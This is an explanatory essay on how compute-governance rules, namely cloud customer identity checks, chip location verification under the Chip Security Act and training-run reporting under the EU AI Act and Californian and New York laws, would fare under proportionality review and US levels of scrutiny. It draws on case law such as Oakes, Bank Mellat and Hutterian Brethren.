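# Would compute monitoring and chip tracking survive constitutional proportionality review?

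## What do the proposed rules collect, and which are already law?

Compute is the processing power that trains or runs an AI model. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips that supply it. Governments have since proposed, and partly adopted, rules that make cloud companies identify their customers, chip sellers and owners account for where the chips are, and developers disclose their largest training runs. These rules collect information about companies and sometimes about individuals, and constitutions limit how a state may do that. Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places test proportionality by asking whether a rule has a legitimate aim, helps achieve it, goes no further than necessary, and does more good than harm. American courts consider many of the same questions under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the First, which protects speech.

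No court appears to have ruled on a compute rule, so predictions of how these rules would fare rest on rulings about comparable schemes, such as bank reporting, SIM-card registration and vessel tracking. Each stage of the proportionality test depends heavily on exactly what a rule collects, from whom, and when.

### Why regulators watch chips

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a mass of data. This takes multiplications and additions on numbers with fractions, each of which is called a FLOP. The whole computation is a training run, and engineers measure its size in total FLOP. Big runs use thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia, wired together in a data centre to work as one machine. A developer without a data centre can rent chips from a cloud provider,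 a service that American rules call infrastructure as a service.

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues make the case for regulating AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that compute is easier to govern than data and algorithms, which copy freely and leave little trace. It is detectable, because a large run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because sellers can withhold physical chips. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access to the records can measure the number of chips, their speed and their hours of use. Its supply chain is also narrow, with a handful of firms designing the chips, making them and building the machines that make them. A state can use these properties to see who is developing what, steer chips towards some users and away from others, or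 enforce rules it has made on other grounds. The paper also warns of risks to privacy and of concentrated power, and recommends leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone.

A cloud provider needs usage data (who rented how many chips for how long) to bill its customers. It has no comparable need for content, meaning the customer's code, training data and model. Most of the duties below concern identity, location and usage, but a few come closer to covering content.

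### The thresholds in numbers

Most of these duties apply above a threshold of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which is easier to understand as a number of chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can in principle perform just under 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth as many. The thresholds stay fixed as chips get faster. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, more than doubles the speed per chip, so fewer than half as many would do the same work.

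American export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's speed regardless of how long it runs. TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and the 2 reflects the two operations in each step. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The licence threshold of 12,000,000 TPP in the newest American rule is thus equivalent to about 760 H100s, or some 330 Blackwell B200s at about 36,000 TPP each. A cluster of that size would need about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years for 10^26.

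| Threshold | Where it appears | Rough size in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guideline on which models count as general-purpose | 29 for 100 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU duty to notify the Commission | 2,900 for 100 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York | 29,000 for 100 days |
| 12,000,000 TPP | US licence rule of November 2026 | 760, whatever they run |
| 10^20 FLOP a second | US reports on computing clusters (revoked order) | 100,000, whatever they run |

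The threshold in the fourth row is less than half the allowance in an earlier American rule. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) described an exception in that rule for "low amounts of compute" that raised no significant security concern. It allowed any one buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is loose because the old figure limited yearly shipments and the new one limits capacity in use.

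### Identity checks on cloud customers

Banks have know-your-customer (KYC) duties to verify who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious dealings. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed extending these duties to companies that rent out AI chips. Providers would have to verify customers, keep records and report cases of concern only above a compute threshold, which government would set with industry and revise as the technology changed. Egan and Heim considered this more precise than an export ban because a provider can cut off a single customer at any time, while a chip is hard to recover once sold.

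The US Commerce Department's proposal of 29 January 2024 had no such floor for its identity checks. It rested on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 on foreign hackers who rent American servers and one from October 2023 on AI. American cloud providers, and the foreign resellers of their services, would have had to work out which customers were foreign and keep a file on each of those, holding:

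- the customer's name and address and, for a company, the jurisdiction of its formation and the places from which it would use the service;
- the names of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it;
- the means and source of payment, including card, account or wallet numbers;
- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer reached or managed the account, with the date and time of each access.

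The last item makes the identity file more like a log of behaviour. The provider would have kept the file for two years after the account closed or fell out of use. It would have certified its checking programme to Commerce every year, but the files would have stayed with the provider unless officials called for them.

The same proposal would also have given providers 15 days to report to Commerce any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would have included the identity details above, the estimated number of operations in the training run, its expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and information on the customer's training practices and security measures, including how it guarded the weights. Providers can't get all of this from their invoices, so in practice customers would have had to answer questions.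 Commerce left the technical definition of the models covered to a later notice.

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order, from the end of his first term, stayed in place, so the identity checks kept their legal basis. Commerce stopped taking comments on the proposal in April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final version, so American cloud providers seem to have no general duty to keep the files it would have required.

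American law now reaches cloud customers through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS took the position that renting out computing power was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in a third country. A new BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to prevent companies from circumventing existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

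Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the core of the rule, section 744.24 of the export regulations (15 CFR 744.24). Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The capacity of linked data centres is counted together. The licence requirement also applies to a later change of use, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

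Those terms don't require a customer file, but a data centre operator cannot tell whether it falls within them without knowing three facts about each large customer: where it has its headquarters, where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and how much compute it uses. The exporter needs the same facts from the operator. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberate ignorance is a poor defence. The rule is therefore in effect a KYC duty. The operator collects the data, the exporter relies on it, and BIS sees it when someone applies for a licence or when the bureau investigates.

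The same rule extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers with an American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule is "interim final", so it took effect immediately, but the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it. Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites, and call some of the rule's statements about the legality of past deployments contestable.

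The November rule also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that BIS had stopped enforcing within months. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), guidance in the Diffusion Rule told cloud providers at risk of abetting an export violation to ask whether the customer meant to export the trained model, and to apply for a licence if the law required one. The export category for model weights, on which that question depended, has also been removed. Earlier in 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had changed its approach to licences for certain chip sales.

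### Location verification of chips

Location verification means any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. The bill on this in Congress is the Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced in May 2025. The original text, as the House Select Committee on China published it, covered chips in export-control classes 3A090 and 3A001.z, which include the advanced AI processors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) presents the bill as a measure against smuggling to the Chinese military.

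In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for the House's annual defence bill. It would have Commerce require, within a year of enactment, that every covered chip sent to or moved within a foreign country have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism need not be in the chip. The definition includes periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination; periodic attestations, by an American-headquartered company or another entity that Commerce judges reliable, that all the chips are accounted for; and "ping-based location verification", in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Commerce would choose the mechanism and could vary it by region and company.

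The data fields are few. Commerce may verify the ownership and location of each exported chip and keep a record of its location and current end-user. To fill that record, it may demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. The final rule may require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, including when there is evidence of tampering. All of these provisions apply when a chip moves to or within a foreign country.

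The bill applies no requirement to chips inside the United States or to chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or physical changes to hardware, but it does not ban such requirements either, and Commerce keeps any powers other statutes give it. Commerce must propose how the rules can apply in countries with data-protection or data-localisation laws. When it designs later, stronger mechanisms, it must give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.

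The bill also borrows two provisions from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most American chip controls. One protects the confidentiality of information the government obtains, and the other exempts the department's decisions from the usual statutory procedures for rule-making and judicial review. Violating the bill would count as violating that Act and carry its criminal penalties.

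The bill's requirements have loosened as it has moved through Congress. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, compares the drafts in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) and shows that the deadline for the first mechanisms grew from 180 days in the 2025 bill to a year in the committee version. The committee version also said that the final rule "includes" a duty to report failures and tampering, while Huizenga's June amendment says "may include". If that wording survives, the scheme's only ongoing report will become optional, as the central record already is.

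The industry and the sponsors disagree about whether the tracking can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

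As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law, but it is close to becoming law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the main package of changes to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, would include it alongside two other chip bills. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills. The agreed text had not appeared by 4 December, so the final wording on records, reports and deadlines remains open. One of the companion bills, the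 AI Overwatch Act, also addresses Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad, and would write part of what the November rule covers into statute.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud firms outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software checks whether chips are at their authorised sites using data the servers send back and communication delays, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia's requirement resembles the bill's, and Faisal notes that the software can serve US government audits, but it is a private company's condition of doing business that no statute compels.

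### Reports of training runs

The third design puts the duty on the developer. The United States tried it first. The October 2023 order on AI required companies to tell the federal government about current or planned training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They had to describe their physical and digital security for the run, say who owned and held the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming (tests that try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model). Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their existence, location and total power. In September 2024 BIS proposed making these reports quarterly. The order's revocation in January 2025 ended the scheme before that rule became final, and no federal duty of this kind has replaced it.

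In the European Union the duty is already law. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. That total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, after the model crosses this threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers allocate chips long before a run begins, so the duty to notify can arise before training ends. The notification must include the information showing that the model has high-impact capabilities, which in practice means an account of its compute. The provider may argue that the model nonetheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. It publishes a list of the models that pose such a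 risk, while protecting trade secrets.

The Act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model, apart from some open-source ones, to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This documentation is more extensive than the notification and covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, its design choices and training methods, the type and origin of its training data, the FLOP and time used for training, and its energy consumption. Much of that is content, though the developer describes it and officials do not inspect it. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test for and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission may fine model providers.

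California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It uses a compute threshold to determine which developers it covers, but does not require them to report how much compute they used. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. It must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

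All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident report gives the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from public-records requests. California mostly requires developers to write their own accounts of risk, much of which must be published, whereas the cloud proposal called for names, payments and access times.

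New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test as California. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

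## How does a court decide whether a rule goes further than it must?

Anyone who challenges one of these duties must first show that it limits a right, such as privacy, property or free expression. The state must then justify the limit, which outside the United States usually means passing the proportionality test that German judges developed. *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence* (Grimm, 2007) describes how the test spread from Germany to most other European countries with judicial review, to the European Court of Human Rights and the European Court of Justice, and to several jurisdictions outside Europe.

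### The four stages

A recent statement of the test comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a dispute over sanctions that Britain imposed because of Russia's war in Ukraine. The judges put four questions to any measure that interferes with a right:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify the interference? (legitimate aim)
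2. Is there a rational connection between the means and the aim? (suitability)
3. Could the state have used a less intrusive measure without compromising the aim? (necessity)
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the general interest? (balancing)

A measure must pass all four tests. The judges decide for themselves whether it does, so a minister cannot succeed just by showing that officials considered the right and reached a reasonable view. The judges still give weight to the government's opinion where it knows more than they do.

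Canada's version comes from a drugs case, *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Police found David Oakes with eight one-gram vials of hashish oil and a little over $600 in cash. Under the Narcotic Control Act, once the prosecution had proved possession, the accused had to prove that he did not mean to sell the drug, and a trafficker could go to prison for life. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects the presumption of innocence, but its section 1 allows limits on rights if the state can show them to be "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". The Supreme Court of Canada turned that phrase into a test close to the German one. The judges accepted that suppressing the drug trade was important enough to justify limiting a right. The law failed at the second stage because they found it "irrational to infer" an intent to traffic from the possession of a very small quantity, in a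 passage quoted by the Canadian legal magazine LawNow.

Laws now rarely fail at the rational-connection stage. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the case law, the Supreme Court has since called this stage "not particularly onerous" and requires the government to show only that it is reasonable to suppose the measure may further its goal. The measure need not do so in every case it covers.

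The state bears the burden of proof at every step, on the civil standard of more likely than not, but what it must prove changes. For the aim, it must name the purpose of the specific measure, and that must be the real purpose at the time of adoption, not a better one found once the case reaches court. Saving money is seldom an acceptable purpose. This matters for the American proposal to identify cloud customers, which rested on one order about foreign hackers and another about AI. A duty to identify every foreign customer makes sense against hackers, who may need only one rented server, but much less sense against people training large models, who need thousands of chips. If a Canadian government defended such a duty as an AI measure, it would have trouble explaining why the duty covered small customers.

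At the necessity stage, the state must show that no less intrusive means would have achieved its aim, and it should bring evidence of why it rejected milder options. Consulting the people affected helps show that it considered several options. Canadian judges also look at what other countries do, so a compute threshold that works in one country can become evidence against another country's rule that lacks one. At the last stage there is little left to prove, and the judge weighs what the measure achieves against the harm it does to the right. The German theorist Robert Alexy has tried to reduce this weighing to a formula.

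Governments need evidence to defend a rule, which is hard to supply when the danger has mostly not happened yet. Choudhry (2006), reviewing two decades of the Oakes test, saw this as its central difficulty, since governments must offer rigorous proof under the test but have to make policy before the facts are in. Canadian courts have compromised by requiring scientific evidence where it exists and, where it is inconclusive or unobtainable, accepting reason and logic that support a reasonable apprehension of harm. A government defending chip tracking as a measure against smuggling could point to smuggling cases, while one defending reports of training runs as a measure against catastrophe would have to rely more on reason and logic.

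Before the four stages, a court checks that the limit is in a law clear enough for people to know what it requires of them. Canadian courts rarely strike down a law as too vague, but that objection has some force against a rule such as the 2024 cloud proposal, which left the definition of the AI models it covered to a later notice.

### A bank that Britain singled out

The case of Bank Mellat, a major Iranian commercial bank, best shows a security measure failing the test. On 9 October 2009 the British Treasury ordered everyone in the UK financial sector to stop doing business with the bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The order, made under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, took effect at once but would lapse unless Parliament approved it within 28 days. The Act required the order to be proportionate to the risk and let the bank apply to the High Court to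 set it aside. The bank applied and lost, then lost again in the Court of Appeal.

In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the bank by five votes to four. Nobody disputed that hindering a nuclear weapons programme was an important aim, but the Treasury could not explain why its order targeted this bank. Ministers had told Parliament that something was wrong with Bank Mellat's internal procedures. In court they dropped that claim and argued that any bank with access to London's markets might end up moving money for the programme. But other Iranian banks posed the same risk, and the Treasury had relied on ordinary financial sanctions and official warnings to deal with them. It was hard to see why those measures were not enough for Bank Mellat too. Lord Sumption, who wrote the lead judgment, found the choice arbitrary and irrational, and out of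 proportion to anything the order could contribute to its aim.

The four dissenting judges thought the Treasury deserved a wide margin of judgment in such a matter. They accepted that it had good reasons for leaving out the other banks, and did not think it decisive that the case it made in court differed from what ministers had told Parliament.

The bank also won, by six votes to three, on the separate ground that the Treasury had given it no warning and so no chance to answer. In the majority's view, fairness entitles a person specifically targeted by such an order to make representations beforehand, unless the statute excludes this or it would be impractical or defeat the order's purpose. Warning the bank would have done no harm, since it could rearrange its affairs as easily after the order as before it. The right to go to court afterwards was not enough, because the damage to the bank's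 business began immediately.

Eugene Shvidler, the businessman in the 2025 case, made a similar argument. Britain had frozen his assets worldwide, and he complained that it had spared other wealthy Russian businessmen in his position. The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument and dismissed his appeal, with Lord Leggatt dissenting. The majority explained that the Treasury had lost in 2013 because it had judged lesser measures sufficient for other banks in the same situation and could not explain why they were insufficient for the bank in that case. A government may start with some targets and leave others for later, but it gets into difficulty when its own reasons apply just as well to people it has left under milder rules.

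Most compute rules avoid this problem because a threshold in FLOP or TPP applies to everyone who crosses it. Rules are more vulnerable where officials choose particular models or countries. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission designate an individual model as posing a systemic risk even if its training compute fell below the threshold. The developer could ask why the Commission chose its model and not a rival's with the same abilities, and whether the Commission heard its case before deciding. A European government that copied the American licence requirement for five named countries would likewise need a reason that applied to those five and not to their neighbours.

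### When is a milder rule good enough?

In most arguments over necessity, the challenger proposes a milder rule, such as a higher threshold, a shorter storage period or occasional audits instead of constant tracking. The state replies that the alternative would not work as well. Who wins depends on how close the alternative must come to the original rule's effectiveness.

In the strict version of the necessity test, common in German law, a milder measure counts only if it is equally effective. Suppose that checking every foreign cloud customer would expose 100 front companies a year, and that checking only those renting more than 100 chips would expose 95. The narrower duty spares almost all customers, but it is less effective, so the broader one is "necessary". A narrower rule nearly always misses something, so a state that can identify what the rule would miss will usually pass this stage.

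Canadian judges are less generous to the state. The alternative need not achieve the aim to the same degree, so long as it does so "in a real and substantial manner". An alternative that caught 95 front companies out of 100 might well qualify, and the state would then have to explain why the last five mattered so much. Yet Canadian courts also say that a government need not accept a less effective option, and that its choice need only fall within a range of reasonable ones. These principles are in tension, which leads to a good deal of litigation.

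The state can win even when challengers propose a less restrictive rule, as it did in the Canadian case *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). Alberta required a photograph on every driving licence and stored the pictures in a database, where facial-recognition software could catch people applying under false names. The Hutterites, a Christian community whose members believe that the Bible forbids them to have their picture taken, proposed licences that had no photograph and could not be used as identification. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement by four votes to three, because each exemption would weaken a database meant to ensure that nobody held two licences. The dissenters replied that more than 700,000 Albertans had no licence and so were not in the database, and that leaving out some 250 Hutterites would make no visible difference.

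Chip tracking resembles Alberta's database more than it resembles most surveillance, because its value depends on complete records. Smugglers would put their chips wherever the records had a gap. The dissenters' reply also applies. If large numbers of chips are already outside the system because they were exported before the rule began, the state will find it harder to insist on tracking the rest.

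The European Union applies a stricter test to personal data: the Court of Justice allows limits on data protection only so far as is "strictly necessary". In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), it applied this test to a rule requiring member states to publish online the name of everyone who received certain farm subsidies, with the amount. Publishing every name served transparency best, but the Court struck down the rule for individuals because the EU's institutions had not considered milder versions, such as naming people only above a certain amount or only if they received aid often. It was enough that such a version would still have contributed effectively to transparency. Four years later, the Court used the same test to strike down the EU's law on retaining telephone and internet records. An EU rule on compute that collected names from everyone would risk being struck down for the same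 reason if nothing showed that its drafters had considered a threshold.

How strictly judges apply the necessity test helps explain where laws fail. Grimm found that most laws that fail in Canada do so at necessity, so the final balancing stage decides few cases. Balancing decides many more cases in Germany, as one would expect if a milder measure counts only when it is fully as effective. According to Department of Justice Canada, the Canadian Supreme Court has only once found that a law passed every other stage and failed at balancing. That case, *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), concerned new restrictions on convicted sex offenders that applied even to crimes committed before Parliament passed the restrictions. A lawyer challenging a compute rule should therefore focus on developing a detailed alternative in Canada, and on how heavily the rule burdens the people it covers in Germany.

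### What American courts do instead

American courts have no general proportionality test. Vicki Jackson, in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality* (2015), notes that many regard the United States as an outlier for this reason. She adds that parts of the test appear in American law under other names, such as "narrow tailoring" and "less restrictive alternatives". The main difference is that an American judge first decides which right is at stake and how directly the law burdens it. This determines the level of scrutiny, which largely determines the result.

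| Test | Aim the state needs | How closely the rule must fit | Who must persuade the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Important enough to limit a right | No milder measure would do, and the gain outweighs the harm | The state |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelling | Narrowly tailored, often the least restrictive means | The state |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Important | Substantially related to the aim; need not be the mildest option | The state |
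| Rational basis | Legitimate | Any rational link | The challenger |
| Fourth Amendment reasonableness | A legitimate need for the search | Need weighed against the intrusion on privacy | The state, if it searched without a warrant |

Rational basis review is the default test for economic regulation. It took hold with *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping milk with added vegetable fat across state lines. The challenger has to rule out every reason that might support the law, including reasons the legislature never mentioned, and almost always loses. A court that sees a compute rule as ordinary business regulation touching no fundamental right will almost certainly uphold it.

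Much depends on the level of scrutiny, as two laws meant to keep children away from online pornography show. The first was a federal law that made it a crime to post material harmful to minors for commercial purposes. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Strict Scrutiny* recounts that in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) the Supreme Court agreed that protecting minors was a compelling interest, but ruled against the law under strict scrutiny because filtering software on the family computer would restrict less speech. The second was a Texas law that required pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally. A law can pass that test even if a milder alternative exists, so Texas won although filtering software was hardly worse than it had been in 2004.

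The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", so a challenger must first show that the government has carried out a search or seizure. Officials normally need a warrant for one, but in several kinds of case judges excuse them from getting it and weigh the government's need against the intrusion on privacy. This resembles the balancing stage of the proportionality test, but no necessity stage comes before it. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), police had stopped every car at a checkpoint to look for drunk drivers. In 75 minutes they stopped 126 vehicles, for about 25 seconds each, and made two arrests. The challengers argued that ordinary patrols would catch more, but the Supreme Court upheld the checkpoint and left the choice among reasonable methods to the police. For inspections that enforce a regulation, the most likely kind in a data centre,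 courts use a special version of this balancing called the administrative-search test, which does set conditions on how an inspection scheme must work.

The levels are also less uniform than the table suggests. In *Strict Judicial Scrutiny*, Richard Fallon (2007) identified at least three versions of strict scrutiny. In the first, the right is close to absolute, and only the threat of a catastrophe can justify infringing it. In the second, judges weigh costs and benefits but give the right extra weight. In the third, judges test whether the legislature had an improper motive, such as hostility to a group or an opinion. A court applying the third version would have little objection to a chip register that covered every owner alike, while a court applying the first would ask how close the catastrophe was.

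### How often laws survive

The legal scholar Gerald Gunther described strict scrutiny in 1972 as "strict in theory, but fatal in fact". Adam Winkler's *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (2006) tested that reputation against every decision applying strict scrutiny that federal courts published between 1990 and 2003, which included 447 final rulings by lower courts and 12 by the Supreme Court. The challenged law survived 30 per cent of the time. The impression that strict scrutiny always strikes laws down came largely from the Supreme Court, which upheld only one law under it from 1990 through 2001.

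Winkler found that federal laws survived in 50 per cent of cases, state laws in 29 per cent and local laws in 17 per cent. The pattern was strong in free-speech cases, even though no doctrine requires judges to treat federal restrictions on speech more leniently. Laws also survived more often in cases about religious liberty, at close to 60 per cent, against an average of 24 per cent in other cases.

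*The Federal Government as a Constitutional Niche in Affirmative Action Cases* (Winkler, 2007), a follow-up study, found that federal affirmative action programmes were twice as likely to survive as state ones, although the Supreme Court had said that the same standard applied to both. Lower-court judges often admitted that they were deferring to the federal government. The Supreme Court has since turned sharply against affirmative action, so these figures are no guide to how such programmes would fare today. The deference is more likely to have lasted, particularly on national security. It would favour the export rules and the Chip Security Act over the developer laws in California and New York.

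These percentages cover only published decisions, and only laws that someone chose to challenge and a judge considered suspect enough for strict scrutiny. The rate fell from 40 per cent in the early 1990s to 20 per cent in the early 2000s, so 50 per cent for a federal law is probably too high now. Since then, the Supreme Court has upheld a few laws under strict scrutiny in speech cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld the ban on giving material support to foreign terrorist organisations, deferring to the government's judgment of the danger. In 2015, it upheld Florida's rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money.

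There is no comparable success rate for proportionality, and a single figure would mislead because courts in different countries hear very different cases. Researchers have instead studied how judges use the test. *Proportionality in Action* (2020) examines the highest courts of Germany, Canada, South Africa, Israel, Poland and India. Its German chapter combines counts of the rights and subjects in a large sample of judgments with close reading of the reasoning. In the book's comparative chapter, *Comparative and Empirical Insights into Judicial Practice*, Kremnitzer, Steiner and Lang (2020) report that several of the six courts do not take the stages strictly in order. Judges let what they learn at one stage affect another, and the three researchers think this is right. A lawyer who assesses each stage separately may therefore be too optimistic. A compute rule with a vague aim, little evidence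 that it works and a poorly chosen threshold might narrowly pass each stage on its own, but fail because the judges considered all three weaknesses together.

Niels Petersen's *Proportionality and Judicial Activism* (2017) examines whether the test lets judges replace the legislature's policies with their own. He compared the German Constitutional Court, the Canadian Supreme Court and the South African Constitutional Court, and found that the test gives judges a lot of discretion, which they mostly decline to use because they know they face institutional constraints. In a short account of the study, he describes their use of proportionality as a check on rationality that makes up for failures in the political process. *Bank Mellat* fits this well, since the majority had no objection to the policy itself, only to its incoherence. On this view, a court is unlikely to strike down chip tracking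 just because it thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated. It is more likely to step in where a rule contradicts itself, or burdens people whom the legislature had no reason to listen to. A small foreign firm renting a few chips, for example, can't defend its interests in Washington and Brussels the way Nvidia and the large cloud companies can.

An American case requires predicting the level of scrutiny first, because Winkler's survival rates apply only under strict scrutiny. Suppose a court has a one in four chance of applying strict scrutiny to a duty to report training runs, and the duty would survive any gentler test. If Congress had made the rule, a 50 per cent survival rate under strict scrutiny would put the overall risk of losing at about one in eight. If a state had made it, the 29 per cent rate would raise that risk to a little under one in five. If strict scrutiny were certain,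 the risks would be 50 and 71 per cent.

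## Whose rights do these rules limit, and does national security weaken the test?

A constitutional test matters only if someone with a right goes to court to defend it. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required American providers to collect information about their foreign customers, and the two groups have very different rights. Most compute rules similarly require one company to report on another company or a person.

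### Who could bring a case?

| Possible claimant | What a compute rule does to it | Main claim in the United States | Main claim in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Makes it build or support location checks | Property, and weak review of business burdens | Business and property rights |
| Cloud provider | Makes it question customers and keep files | Fourth Amendment right in its own records | Business and property rights |
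| Corporate customer | Puts its identity and usage in a file | Weak, because the provider holds the file | Business and property rights |
| Employee or owner | Puts a name or working hours in a file | Weak, for the same reason | Privacy and data protection |
| Foreign company abroad | Cuts off supply, or sends auditors | Usually none | Much the same as a European company, where EU law applies |

American federal courts hear only claimants with a concrete injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups who believed that the government was intercepting their calls abroad, because they could not show that it was. A cloud provider can show an injury because the rule regulates it directly, but a customer may be unable to, since it may never learn that an official has read its file.

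In the United States, the provider often has the easiest route into court but the least privacy to defend, and it cannot simply argue the customer's case, because Fourth Amendment rights belong to the person whose privacy the search invades. When Microsoft challenged secret government demands for its customers' emails, a federal judge in Seattle ruled in 2017 that the company could not assert the customers' Fourth Amendment rights, though he let it pursue its own First Amendment complaint about the gag orders. Customers who sue for themselves face the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business.

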